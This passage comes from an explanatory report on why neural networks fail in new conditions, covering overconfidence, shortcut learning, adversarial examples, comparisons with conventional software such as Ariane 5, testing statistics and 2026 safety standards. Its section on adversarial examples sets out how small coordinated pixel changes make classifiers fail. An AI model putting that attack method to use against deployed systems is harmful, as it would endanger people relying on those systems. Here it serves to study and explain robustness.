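A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows. For almost any starting input, one class has the highest rate, so its lead grows without limit and its probability approaches 1.

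The proof assumes that no two classes' scores have the same slope in that last region. The one-unit example breaks this assumption for inputs below zero, where the unit is off and the probability stays at 0.27 however negative the input gets. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having flat stretches like this in every direction.

They also tested the prediction by multiplying all the pixel values in images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the network assigned 99.9% confidence to one class. The factor needed was typically 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

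These scaled-up images are not real images, though. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images within these limits. Overconfidence is less extreme within this range. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs from the ten classes it had learned and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of them. An even split between the classes would have given each one 10%. The digit network was only 46% confident on noise within the normal range of brightness.

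In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported an earlier test with noise that could go beyond that range. They fed 10,000 samples to another digit network, whose units also respond in straight lines. The network assigned a probability above one half to some digit in 98% of cases, with an average confidence of 93%. The contrast with the 46% is consistent with confidence growing with distance, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

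A network can learn from examples without producing this result. A radial basis function network uses units that respond only to inputs near a stored point. Its class scores all approach zero far from every stored point, and Hein and colleagues proved that the probabilities then approach an even split. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such a network never classified noise as a digit. But its units generalise poorly, since they do not respond to a familiar object that has changed much, and deeper versions were hard to train. They think networks made of nearly linear parts became popular because they are easy to train, and that overconfidence is one drawback of this design.

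Changing the training data helps somewhat. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, along with versions altered to produce high confidence, and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise from 83% to about 10%, but its average confidence on photographs of other kinds of object stayed at 76%. The theorem holds even after this training, so a large enough input would still produce near-certainty.

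People tend to hesitate when they meet something strange, and they expect the same of a machine. A doctor who sees "99%" beside a diagnosis will probably assume the case is familiar. But in a ReLU network, the confidence can be that high because the case is unlike anything in the training data.

### Shortcuts

A network can fail even on an ordinary input because it has learned to rely on the wrong feature, as Pomerleau's did with the ditch. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions, such as real use.

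In one experiment, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched the type of object, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' positions and ignore their shapes.

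At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test. A network could classify the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over the other two, although people assume that shape is what the network is meant to learn. The shortcut is therefore a case of underspecification, and the network adopts whichever rule it learns most easily. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that the usual training methods favour simple functions, and that the usual loss does little to make a network keep learning once it has found one feature that works.

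This can happen under the delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error. If position alone already produces an output of 0.98 where the target is 1, the error is only 0.02, and the weights that would carry information about shape hardly change. This network also had a separate weight for every point in the picture, which made position easy to use. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

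Networks that recognise cows in meadows have failed to recognise them on beaches, and one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks classified it as an elephant. Collecting more photographs does not necessarily help, because cows mostly stand on grass in large collections too.

The best-known medical example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random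 guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 was also misleading, because when Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital system separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A network can score higher on the combined X-rays than on either set alone if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from, since the records showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays at all, would have scored 0.861.

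A second network, trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 squares, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the source seem to be spread across the whole image, perhaps because hospitals use different equipment or compress their files differently.

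Zech and colleagues used separate networks to recognise hospitals and to detect pneumonia, though the study is often retold as if one network had learned to do both. The evidence that the pneumonia detector also used information that identified the hospital comes from another experiment, in which they built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospital systems and varied only how common pneumonia was in each.

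| Pneumonia in the training set | AUC on new X-rays from the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue, the internal score rose, while the scores in Indiana were lower than with balanced data. This is good evidence of a shortcut, since the sets were built to differ in little else. A developer who watched only the internal score would have picked the worst network. The study has weaknesses. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Networks trained at a single hospital system also did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the system where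 they were trained, although each did worse at the other large system.

In the mixed data, the hospital helps to predict pneumonia, so the network with the best score has to use it. Retraining this detector with a different seed would therefore not have fixed the problem. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, where a network without the flaw could have scored just as well. In other cases, how heavily a network relies on a shortcut depends on chance. They trained 100 versions of the language network BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and checked whether they associated occupations with men or women. All 100 did the main task about equally well, but the correlation between their associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

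A network that seems to ignore the background in clear pictures may still carry information about it. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) edited the background texture of photographs and followed the effect through several networks. Information about the background survived deep into the network, where some units pushed the output one way and others pushed it the opposite way, partly cancelling each other. This balance can change with the conditions. In a network trained on pictures of pets, blurring the photographs cut accuracy from 88% to 26%. A larger share of the opposing effects cancelled, but the overall strength of the background's effect still rose by about 60% on Shu's measure. The pattern differed between network designs, so it refines the account of shortcuts but is not a general law.

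Geirhos and colleagues trace people's surprise at these failures to what they call the "same strategy assumption", the belief that a machine that does a task as well as a person does it in the same way. Researchers have made the same mistake with animals. Rats in one laboratory seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colours, which they can barely do, but they were actually smelling the paint. Similarly, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with perfect accuracy whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. They noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed.

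### Many small changes add up

The remaining mechanism became famous through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail but which can look unchanged to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these inputs cause errors mainly because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Many researchers had at first blamed the high nonlinearity of deep networks.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs. An attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. The most effective choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε, so that every change pushes the score in the same direction. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

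change in score = ε × m × n

If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs and each weight has size 0.1, changing every input by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5. A score of −2 becomes 3, and the sigmoid's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.95. With only ten inputs, the same attack would add 0.05 to the score and barely change the probability. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

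Random changes of the same size barely move the score, because about half of them raise it and half lower it. In the example with 1,000 inputs, changing each one by 0.05 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.16. An increase of that size would take the probability from 0.12 to only 0.14. A developer who tests a network by adding random noise can therefore get a reassuring result and learn very little about its worst case.

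Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a plain linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits. For deep networks, they calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then changed every pixel in that direction by the same small amount. One such network misclassified 89% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 98%. On a large photograph, changing pixels by the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record was enough to change a network's answer.

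This arithmetic explains how invisible changes can have a large effect, but not why the weights point in those directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of the directions reflect real patterns, whereas researchers had usually attributed them to noise or other accidents of training. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they call a feature useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted small change to every input, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training strengthens both kinds because both lower the average loss.

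"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) reports an experiment in which a network was trained on pictures that looked mislabelled. The researchers took CIFAR-10 photographs, chose a new class at random for each, and altered the picture very slightly so that an existing network assigned it to that class. They used the new class as the label, so a person might see a dog labelled "ship" or a truck labelled "frog". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. The slight alterations must have contained information that is also present in real pictures of the new classes.

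Later work found that a small amount of visible information had slipped through, which might have helped the network. But in another version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues moved every class to a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled "ship". Anything a network learned from the visible animals would then lower its test score. The new network still got 43.7% right.

The two explanations are fairly compatible. A weighted sum would pick up weak but real patterns spread over thousands of pixels, and an attacker can reverse them all at once. But the researchers describe the network differently. Goodfellow and colleagues compare it to a Potemkin village, a fine front with little behind it. Ilyas and colleagues hold that the network has found good evidence, though people do not use it.

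The claim that people cannot see it may be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and chose from a list the label they thought a computer had given. They did better than chance on most of the images. Predicting a network's mistakes in advance, without a list to choose from, would be much harder.

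This remains the most disputed of the four mechanisms. Ilyas and colleagues point out that another researcher built adversarial examples that exploit no useful pattern, so the mechanism they propose cannot be the only cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that researchers have still not agreed on the fundamental mechanism. They suggest superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. The features therefore have to share units, so each one slightly activates unrelated features. Suppose one feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. If one of the 50 is active at a strength of 0.2, it adds a spurious 0.02 to the first feature, which the network can learn to disregard. If an attacker activates all 50 at that strength, together they add 1.

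Gorton and Lewis tested this in tiny networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. When they adjusted the data so that the networks packed in more features, the networks generally became easier to attack. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, the networks packed in fewer features. These results are evidence that packing and vulnerability affect each other. They could test only the second effect in ResNet18, an image network of realistic size, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly. The result agreed with their theory but does not show that superposition is the main cause in large networks. Their theory also keeps part of each older explanation. Small effects still add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues said, and the features that interfere are often useful, which would explain why a network could learn anything from the mislabelled pictures.

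Adversarial examples matter less to the argument about trust than their fame suggests, because fog, a new camera or a different hospital does not change every pixel in the worst possible way, and random changes mostly cancel out. But the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found may matter in ordinary use too. If a network relies on patterns too faint for people to notice, blur or file compression could plausibly remove them while leaving a picture that looks fine to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues add that people live in three dimensions and have no intuition for how hundreds of small effects can combine. Someone who compares the original and altered pictures by eye will judge them to be the same and have no reason to expect the network to give different answers.

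The usual repair for this weakness is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. Earlier researchers had found that it can increase a network's reliance on misleading features such as the background, so that the network resists attacks better but copes worse with a natural shift in the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, showed that it can increase or reduce this reliance, depending on how closely the misleading feature goes with the label in the training data and which feature separates the classes more easily. If the association is only moderately strong, small changes to every input tend to reduce the reliance. If it is very strong, they help only when the genuine feature is easier to learn. Wang and colleagues derived this for linear classifiers and checked it on artificial data, so it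 does not predict how a particular deep network will respond. A developer who has made a network more resistant to attack would still have to test separately whether it copes better or worse with data from a new hospital.

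## How does this differ from failure in conventional software?

Hand-written programs largely avoid these four mechanisms. They have other faults, but the argument about trust rests on the assumption that engineers can manage those more easily. Automatic braking is a useful test case because a car company could write rules for it or train a network to do it.

In the rule-based version, radar measures the distance d to whatever is ahead and the speed v at which the car is closing on it. The car brakes when

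d < v × t + v² / (2a)

Here t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate at which they slow the car. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car closing at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) brakes when the gap is under 35 metres. In the learned version, a network receives camera images and radar readings and outputs the probability that the car should brake. The car brakes when this probability exceeds one half. Engineers chose the training examples and the threshold, but not the weights.

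### One brake, written two ways

In conventional software, a braking rule is both a program and a specification. Lohn, who also uses braking as his example, points out that the designer decides in advance how the car will respond, so reviewers can check the code against those decisions. When the braking is learned, nobody makes these decisions explicitly, and the car's response to a particular scene emerges only in use, after testing and certification.

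Aircraft engineers depend on a chain of requirements, in which each detailed requirement follows from a more general one. For a car's brake, the chain might run from "do not hit pedestrians" to "detect a pedestrian at 40 metres" and on to particular lines of code. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that learning breaks this chain, because the designer cannot derive the weights from the requirement above them. Physics can explain why a braking rule contains v², but nothing comparable explains why a weight is 0.37.

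But the rule does an easier job than the network. It reacts to a distance and cannot tell a child from a drifting plastic bag. A programmer who wanted that distinction would need rules for what children look like from every angle, in any clothes and any light. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), observe that engineers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), cite perception in poor visibility as an aviation problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. The specification is therefore missing as much because of the task as because of the network, and a company that refused to use networks would often have no product.

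The two brakes also differ in how they signal errors. If the radar cable comes loose, the rule-based program has no value for d, and it can stop and light a warning lamp. The network produces a probability for any image of the right size. If it fails to recognise an overturned lorry, it may output 0.03, just as it would for an empty road. It may be this confident because scores can grow large for images far from the training data.

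Conventional programs can fail silently too. Suppose the radar reports speed in metres per second, but a programmer thinks it reports kilometres per hour and divides by 3.6. The program treats 20 metres per second as about 5.6, and the car doesn't brake until the gap is under 5 metres instead of 35. Every number is valid, so the program raises no error.

After a collision, an engineer can find a mistake in conventional software by replaying the recorded readings and following the calculation line by line. Replaying a recording through a neural network reproduces the wrong output, but thousands or millions of weights contributed to it, and no single weight is at fault. The FAA also expects trouble with a standard exercise in which engineers list every way a part can fail and what would follow, because the engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

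The programmer repairs the rule by deleting the division by 3.6, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. Repairing the network usually means adding examples of overturned lorries and retraining it, which can alter every weight. Sculley and colleagues named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It applies to changes in the inputs, the choice of data, the training settings and nearly anything else engineers can adjust.

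Changing one input to a learned system can change how much the system relies on another. Suppose a system estimates the distance to an obstacle by taking a weighted average of a radar reading and a camera reading. If their errors are independent and equally large, the best weights are 0.5 each. If the company then switches to a cheaper radar whose errors have four times the variance, the best weights become 0.2 for the radar and 0.8 for the camera. The camera hasn't changed, but the retrained system relies on it more, so low sun that dazzles the camera does more harm than before.

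Improving one part of a system can make a neural network less accurate. If a camera has always reported distances 10% too long, a network trained on its readings will have learned to compensate. When the supplier corrects the camera, the network goes on compensating, and its estimates become wrong. Sculley and colleagues warn that leaving a network alone and training a second one to correct its errors can end in deadlock, because the second network depends on the first one's errors, and improving the first can make the whole system worse.

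Repairs to conventional software are not always local either. Good programmers divide a program into modules with few connections between them, so that changing one does not disturb the others, but many programs fall short of this. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. They also say that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, since at most 5% of a mature system might be learning code, while the rest moves data in and out of it.

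The two brakes hardly differ on the last point of comparison, whether every copy fails alike. A company that installs the same program in a million cars installs the same fault in all of them, whether the program consists of rules or weights. Lohn contrasts this with human drivers, whose diversity gives some protection against the whole fleet failing at once. But uniformity also lets engineers test one copy in depth and apply the result to the rest, which they cannot do with human drivers.

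### Small changes and sudden failures

A small change can make conventional software behave erratically, as it can with neural networks. Programming pioneer Edsger Dijkstra warned in 1988 that changing one bit, the smallest possible change in a digital system, can have drastic effects. If a car's computer stores a speed of 20 in 16 bits and the bit worth 16,384 flips, the stored speed becomes 16,404. If a programmer types ">" instead of "<" in the braking rule, the car brakes when the road is clear and drives into obstacles.

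A network's output, by contrast, usually changes smoothly with its inputs and weights, so most small changes to a network do little. Exceptions include the sign bits that Galil and colleagues flipped and the directions that adversarial attacks exploit. The rule-based brake switches abruptly at 35 metres, but engineers accept this because they set that threshold and know where it is.

### Ariane 5

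The best-known case of conventional software running in conditions it was not built for is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a number that was too large for the 16-bit format the software tried to convert it to.

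The rocket measured its position and movement with two units running side by side, one active and one as a backup. Their software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the instruments before launch and had no purpose after liftoff. It still ran for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown paused at the last moment. Controllers had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for consistency with Ariane 4, presumably because the code worked well.

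During alignment, the program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had stayed within this limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different early flight path and built up much more horizontal velocity, so the value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed, about ten seconds before the alignment program would have switched itself off.

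Engineers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight-path data, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification.

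The software detected the error, but it was designed to respond by shutting the unit down. That made sense for a random hardware fault, since the backup would probably be healthy. But here the backup ran the same program on the same movements, and it had failed a moment earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions, and aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the rocket.

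Neural network researchers would call this distribution shift. The software had worked in one range of conditions and failed in another, and its good record on Ariane 4 had made people reluctant to change it. A specification existed, but it omitted the condition that mattered. The backup system did not help because it was identical to the primary.

Engineers could learn more about the accident, both before and after it happened, than they can about a network's failure. The Inquiry Board began work on 13 June, and by the time it reported on 19 July it had read the memory of the recovered units, reproduced the failure in simulation and found the unprotected instruction in the code. Engineers could fix the fault by protecting one conversion or by switching off a function that the rocket did not need. They could also have found it before the launch, because the planned flight path exceeded a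 definite limit in the code. The Board wrote that an explicit list of the unit's operating limits would have revealed the mismatch, and that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the failure. A trained network has no line of code that contains the speed, fog density or camera model at which it will stop working.

Conventional software loses this advantage when it becomes too tangled to understand. David Parnas, a software engineer who had called for skilled programmers to write programs in place of neural networks, acknowledged this in a reply printed with *A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning*. He wrote that the danger exists whenever developers do not know exactly how their program behaves, and that they rarely know, because the systems they build are so complex and badly structured. The remaining difference is whether engineers can inspect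 the program. They can inspect small, carefully written programs but not deep networks, and a great deal of ordinary commercial software falls somewhere in between.

### What a clean test record can show

When engineers cannot inspect a component, they have to rely more on testing. Suppose a brake goes through n trials, each with the same probability p of failure, and that no trial affects another. The probability that it passes every trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a perfect record unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this probability to 5%:

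(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, statisticians who see no failures in 100 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

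A car camera that takes ten images a second would collect three million in 83 hours of driving, but images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than three million independent trials. For the strictest aviation level, one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours of use without a failure, which would take a thousand machines running day and night more than 340 years.

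The tests must also resemble actual use. Suppose a network passes three million independent tests in dry weather, but 1% of its driving will be in snow, where it fails once in every thousand situations. Snow alone then produces one failure in 100,000 situations overall, ten times the limit that the tests seemed to establish, because that limit holds only for dry roads. Retraining also weakens the evidence, because the three million tests were of a network with different weights.

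All of this also applies to the rule-based brake if engineers treat it as a sealed box, but they can analyze its formula instead. The braking distance in the formula increases with speed, and a few lines of algebra can show that it leaves enough room at every speed if the values for the delay and the deceleration are right. Engineers then need tests mainly to check those two values and the radar. They seldom have such a proof for a large network, and the proofs that exist cover only limited changes to an input.

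### How reliable a component must be

Safety standards sort systems into levels, often called safety integrity levels, by how much harm a failure could do. Lohn compares these levels with the reliability of neural networks in 2020. In his summary, aviation standards allow about one failure per thousand hours in the least critical rated systems, but only one per billion hours in the most critical. The four automotive levels run from A (about one failure per million hours) to D (about one per 100 million). A general industrial standard also rates systems that operate only occasionally, from one failure in ten uses to one in ten thousand.

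Car makers choose a safety level by scoring a possible failure on severity (from 1 to 3), exposure, meaning how often the dangerous situation arises (from 1 to 4), and controllability (from 1 for easily controlled to 3 for uncontrollable). In Lohn's table of all 36 combinations, the level depends only on the sum of the scores. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower totals need no level. If a braking fault could kill and the situation arises often, but an attentive driver can easily correct it, the total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is level B. If the car is automated and nobody is watching the road, controllability goes from 1 to 3, and the same fault totals 10 and requires level D.

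The best image classifiers of 2020 got more than 1% of images wrong on ImageNet, the large photograph collection, even when Lohn counted an answer as correct if it was among a network's top five guesses. Ten images a second is 36,000 an hour. To stay within one failure per thousand hours, a classifier may therefore make at most

0.001 / 36,000 ≈ 0.00000003 errors per image

An accuracy of 0.99999997 reaches only the lowest level listed for aviation. The lowest level for cars is a thousand times stricter. A classifier that got one image in 100 wrong would have to look at only one image every ten hours to reach aviation's lowest level. Lohn concludes that reliability is a more immediate problem for AI than testing, because networks fall short even on images of the kind they were trained on.

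The calculation probably exaggerates the gap for a real vehicle. It counts every misclassified image as a system failure, but a braking system that misses a pedestrian in one image can detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, five misses in a row would happen once in ten billion sequences. They are not independent, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one image will usually hide them in the next, so the true rate is between one in a hundred and one in ten billion. ImageNet also counts confusing two dog breeds as an error, although that would not endanger anyone on a road.

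Lohn admits that a one-in-a-million error rate may be an unfair goal for image classification. He notes that networks had already outperformed people on ImageNet, and that industries have spent a century designing systems around fallible people. He considers certifying AI as an operator, much like licensing a driver or pilot, but thinks this is unlikely soon. Some standards bodies reject failure rates for software altogether. The aviation software standard DO-178C, which he quotes, states that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified like that of a random hardware fault. Conventional software is approved largely on the basis of how engineers specify, review and test it, and a network cannot easily be approved the same way.

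A system can be more reliable than its parts. Two independent components that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together once in a million, and under the car makers' rules two suitable level B components can together meet level D. Both cases require the components to fail independently, which Ariane 5's main and backup units did not. Two networks trained on the same pictures may not fail independently either, because they can learn the same shortcut even if their training started from different random weights.

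Lohn's other argument is about how networks perform outside their training conditions. He altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths, and tested five standard image networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though in some cases it fell quickly. With one kind of blur, it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off far above chance. Many small patches, like falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. The networks also had different weaknesses: two were comparatively robust to changes in brightness and two others to noise, and similar designs did not always behave alike.

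For speech, Lohn used published results for Deep Speech 2, a network that transcribes recordings. The figures are the percentage of words that the network and human listeners got wrong:

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reading | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.6% | 31.3% |

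Neither the network's accuracy nor the people's collapsed on any set, and Lohn describes the network's decline as gradual and comparable in size to theirs. That description is a little generous, because the error rate doubled for people and quadrupled for the network between clear reading and real noise. The training data may also have included similar accents and noise, so these conditions may not have been wholly new to the network. Lohn made no comparison with people for the photographs.

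A smooth average can also conceal sudden failures. If the network's answer for each of the 1,000 photographs flips from right to wrong at a particular strength of blur, with these flips spread evenly over the ten strengths, the network gets 100 more photographs wrong at each step. This looks like graceful degradation, even though the network failed abruptly on every photograph. A developer sees the overall curve, but a driver relying on the network to brake sees one scene at a time and can experience a sudden failure. Lohn's results are good evidence against the idea that networks as a whole collapse at the edge of their training data, but they do not make individual failures easier to foresee.

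He suggests that certifiers sort situations into bands by how far they are from the training data, then estimate how often a system will encounter each band and how often it will fail there. Suppose 99% of situations are familiar, and the system fails in one in a million of them; 0.9% are somewhat unfamiliar, and it fails in one in 10,000; and 0.1% are very unfamiliar, and it fails in one in 100. It would then fail about 12 times per million situations, and roughly 84% of those failures would come from the very unfamiliar situations, where the developer has the least data.

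### Testing without an answer key

Testing a brake on new scenes normally requires someone to label each one with the right answer. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking whether two outputs are related as they should be. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 143 degrees, because the sines of x and 180 − x are equal. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong.

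Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun applied this method to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Part of Apollo finds obstacles with lidar, which measures distances by laser and represents a scene as points. Zhou and Sun reasoned that a few stray points outside the area where the car drives should never stop the software from detecting an obstacle on the road. They took scenes from Apollo's published training data, each normally containing more than 100,000 points, and added ten random points outside the driving area. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software no longer detected an obstacle on the roadway. The Apollo team confirmed that this could happen because the system was "deep learning trained".

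In their follow-up letter, *A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning*, Zhou and Sun reported that one of the ten points was enough to cause the failure in 24 of the 27 cases, and two were enough in the other three. A speck in the air or ordinary sensor noise could produce such a point. These inputs were training scenes with hardly anything added, whereas Lewis and Denning had warned about unanticipated situations and Parnas about data radically different from the training set.

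The result does not mean that Apollo missed 2.7% of obstacles on the road. If single points cause nearly all the failures, a randomly placed point would hide an obstacle in only about 0.3% of tests. A car also scans its surroundings many times a second, so an obstacle that vanishes from one scan may reappear in the next. But the failure was far from extraordinary, and a conventional accuracy test on the unaltered scenes would have missed it.

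Metamorphic testing also works on conventional programs, but it supplies part of the specification that a neural network lacks. Nobody can fully specify what an obstacle looks like, but engineers can require that adding a speck beside the road never makes the network miss an obstacle it had detected, and a computer can check this on as many scenes as they like. The method tests consistency rather than correctness, so a network that missed the same obstacle with and without the speck would pass.

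### Standards in 2026

Aviation and car safety rules assume that someone can explain the design of a critical part. Regulators have not banned learned components, and the FAA expects its general regulations, which require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, to remain adequate for them. But it calls the detailed guidance on software and complex hardware "not adequate" for them, mainly because engineers cannot trace requirements to weights. It acknowledges that the resulting uncertainty is a barrier to adoption.

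The FAA separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess a fixed network before use and reassess each updated version. For a system that changes in flight, they would have to assure the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research problem. The agency plans to begin where failures do little harm, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones, and to extend the methods to more critical functions as it gains experience. The newest standard for aircraft collision avoidance already uses risk models developed with machine learning.

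Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, reasons similarly. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, it noted that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by working down from requirements, as they would for conventional software (EASA, 2026). It therefore wants evidence about the data as well as the model, including how developers selected and labelled examples, whether those examples represent the conditions of use, and how operators will detect later drift in the data. It also insists that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation.

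EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people, but not advanced automation that works with little or no human intervention. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

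The technical standard for how manufacturers should develop and check airborne machine learning is also unfinished. A joint committee of two standards bodies has worked on the subject since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The target for supporting documents, including one on example uses, is mid-2027.

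ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, explains how to apply the existing car safety standard, ISO 26262, to AI systems in mass-produced vehicles. It combines numerical targets with qualitative arguments and covers the whole life of a dataset, from the first requirements to maintenance. Its provisions for vehicles in service include validating and approving a system again after retraining, which fits the finding of Sculley and colleagues that retraining can change everything. It is a "publicly available specification", which is produced faster and is less settled than a full international standard, and ISO states that it does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. A company that follows the specification still needs a robotaxi permit wherever the local authorities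 require one.

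## How far does performance fall in new conditions, and what has reduced the fall?

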